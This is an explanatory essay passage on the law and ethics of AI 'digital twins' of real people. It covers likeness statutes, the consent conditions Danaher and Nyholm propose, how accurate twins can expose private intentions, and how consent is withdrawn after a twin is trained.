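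The NO FAKES Act would create a nationwide right over voice and visual likeness. People and companies would be liable for distributing unauthorised replicas, and platforms for hosting replicas they know the person didn't consent to (S&P Global, 2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn's office reported that the Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously to advance the bill towards the full Senate (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026).

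None of the four would stop a text-only twin from giving Lena's opinions in her clipped style. Tennessee's law might help if a company used her name to sell something. Copyright protects the sentences she wrote, though her employer may own them, and it doesn't protect her style or views. China may go further, since Caixin Global reports that an AI-generated style recognisable as a particular person's may infringe personality rights under the Civil Code. Lena could also sue for defamation if the twin attributed something false and damaging to her. But truth is normally a defence, so the more accurately the twin gave her views, the weaker her case would be.

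### Digital duplicates

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call such systems digital duplicates, meaning partial recreations of a real person that act with some independence. In *The ethics of personalised digital duplicates* (2024), they propose conditions under which it is permissible to make and use one:

- the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use
- it does at least some good
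- the people who deal with it know what it is
- someone takes appropriate steps to limit the harm and risk
- the situation doesn't call for the real person's presence.

They mean these conditions as a minimum that people with different moral views could accept. Allaire's twin at Circle seems to meet them when it comments on a draft plan. It would fail the last condition if he had it tell employees they were losing their jobs. Jack Luo's agent fails the first, and many people would say courtship fails the last as well.

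The conditions leave some problems in this section unresolved. Consent to "continuing use" could mean one signature or a fresh decision for each new subject. The conditions require consent only from the person being copied, so Lena's appearance in Omar's log counts only as a possible harm. Almost any twin benefits someone, so requiring a benefit would rule out few of them.

In a 2024 commentary, Cristina Voinea and colleagues raise a different worry, that duplicates could make relationships less valuable, since part of a relationship's value comes from the limited time people have for one another. They were responding to Danaher and Nyholm, who had asked whether duplicates make a person less scarce and therefore less valuable. If Omar's twin answers Lena's messages all day, she gets more replies, but they no longer show that he gave up part of his evening for her. Omar's consent doesn't resolve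 this, because the loss is Lena's. Telling her helps, because she can then decide whether to keep writing. The Harvard students who wanted to meet Lou Shipley in person evidently saw a difference between him and a simulation of him.

Omar may send short answers, or none, because nobody is entitled to his evenings. A defender of duplicates could raise this in reply, but a short answer from Omar doesn't mislead the recipient about how much he wrote, as a long answer from his duplicate could.

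### When a closer likeness does more harm

More accurate twins would still need consent. Accuracy would help with Jack Luo's complaint that his profile wasn't really him, and with the problem that an employer who consults a bad twin of Lena will misjudge her. But the photographs of June Chong were a perfect likeness, and she objected because she hadn't given consent.

An accurate twin can also reveal what a person has chosen to keep private. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees plan to resign this year, and the company builds a twin of each employee from their messages and asks it, "Do you plan to resign this year?"

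| | Weak twins | Better twins |
|---|---|---|
| Planning to leave and flagged | 30 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Not planning to leave but flagged | 95 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 70% |

The better twins spare 76 people a false suspicion, but they also expose 15 more people who had told nobody. They make the flags reliable enough for a manager to act on, whereas a sensible manager would ignore the list produced with the weak twins.

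Bargaining is another example. If Omar had a good twin of Ruth, he could try offers on it until it accepted one, and learn beforehand that she would take $800 for the piano. A poor twin would give him the wrong price. Lena might also lose her job to a twin, but only if it were good enough to do her work.

Accuracy matters even when a person has consented to being simulated, because a twin that misstates her views harms her and misleads everyone else. Without consent, greater accuracy reduces some wrongs and increases others. For now, survey twins perform poorly on most subjects, which limits how much they can expose about a person. But they did best on policy questions and political ideology, and political opinions are among the kinds of information that European law protects most strictly.

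### Changing one's mind

A twin built from Lena's messages at 25 will keep giving the opinions she held at 25 until someone updates it. Better technology can also make a twin more accurate without the person doing anything new, as happened when Park and colleagues rebuilt their twins with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Twins given only the interviews matched 69.4% of participants' General Social Survey answers, and adding their other survey answers raised this to 72.8%. A smaller model fine-tuned on other participants' answers reached 75.2%. The consent terms had at least warned participants about such improvements. The promise to honour withdrawals also expires, when the youngest participants, who were 18, will be about 43.

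The effect of withdrawing consent depends on how the twin was built. If the person's record sits in a prompt, deleting the record ends the twin. If the twin uses an adapter trained only on that person, deleting the adapter also ends it. When a developer has trained one model on thousands of people, each person's influence is spread through the weights, and the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without that person's data. Skill files are small and easy to delete, but Zhou and colleagues designed them to move between agents, so other people may have copies. The program also archives the old version whenever a user makes a correction, so removing the twin requires deleting the archive as well.

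Under the GDPR, people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of their data unlawful. It also can't undo what a twin has already said. If Lena withdraws consent in April, her client will still have heard from her twin in March that the deadline could move.

Permissions could expire instead. Lena's twin might stop after a year unless she renewed her permission, and her employer might have to ask again whenever it changed the model or wanted to use the twin for something else. She might renew by reflex, so the request should show her some answers the twin had recently given in her name. She could then keep it for invoices but stop it from discussing clients.

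The dead can't renew or withdraw their consent. After the college-admissions adviser Zhang Xuefeng died, a project called "Zhang Xuefeng.skill" tried to turn his expertise into an AI system, Caixin Global reports. The GDPR doesn't cover the dead, though member states may make their own rules. Denmark's draft law would protect people's appearance and voice for 50 years after death, but people went to Zhang for his advice.
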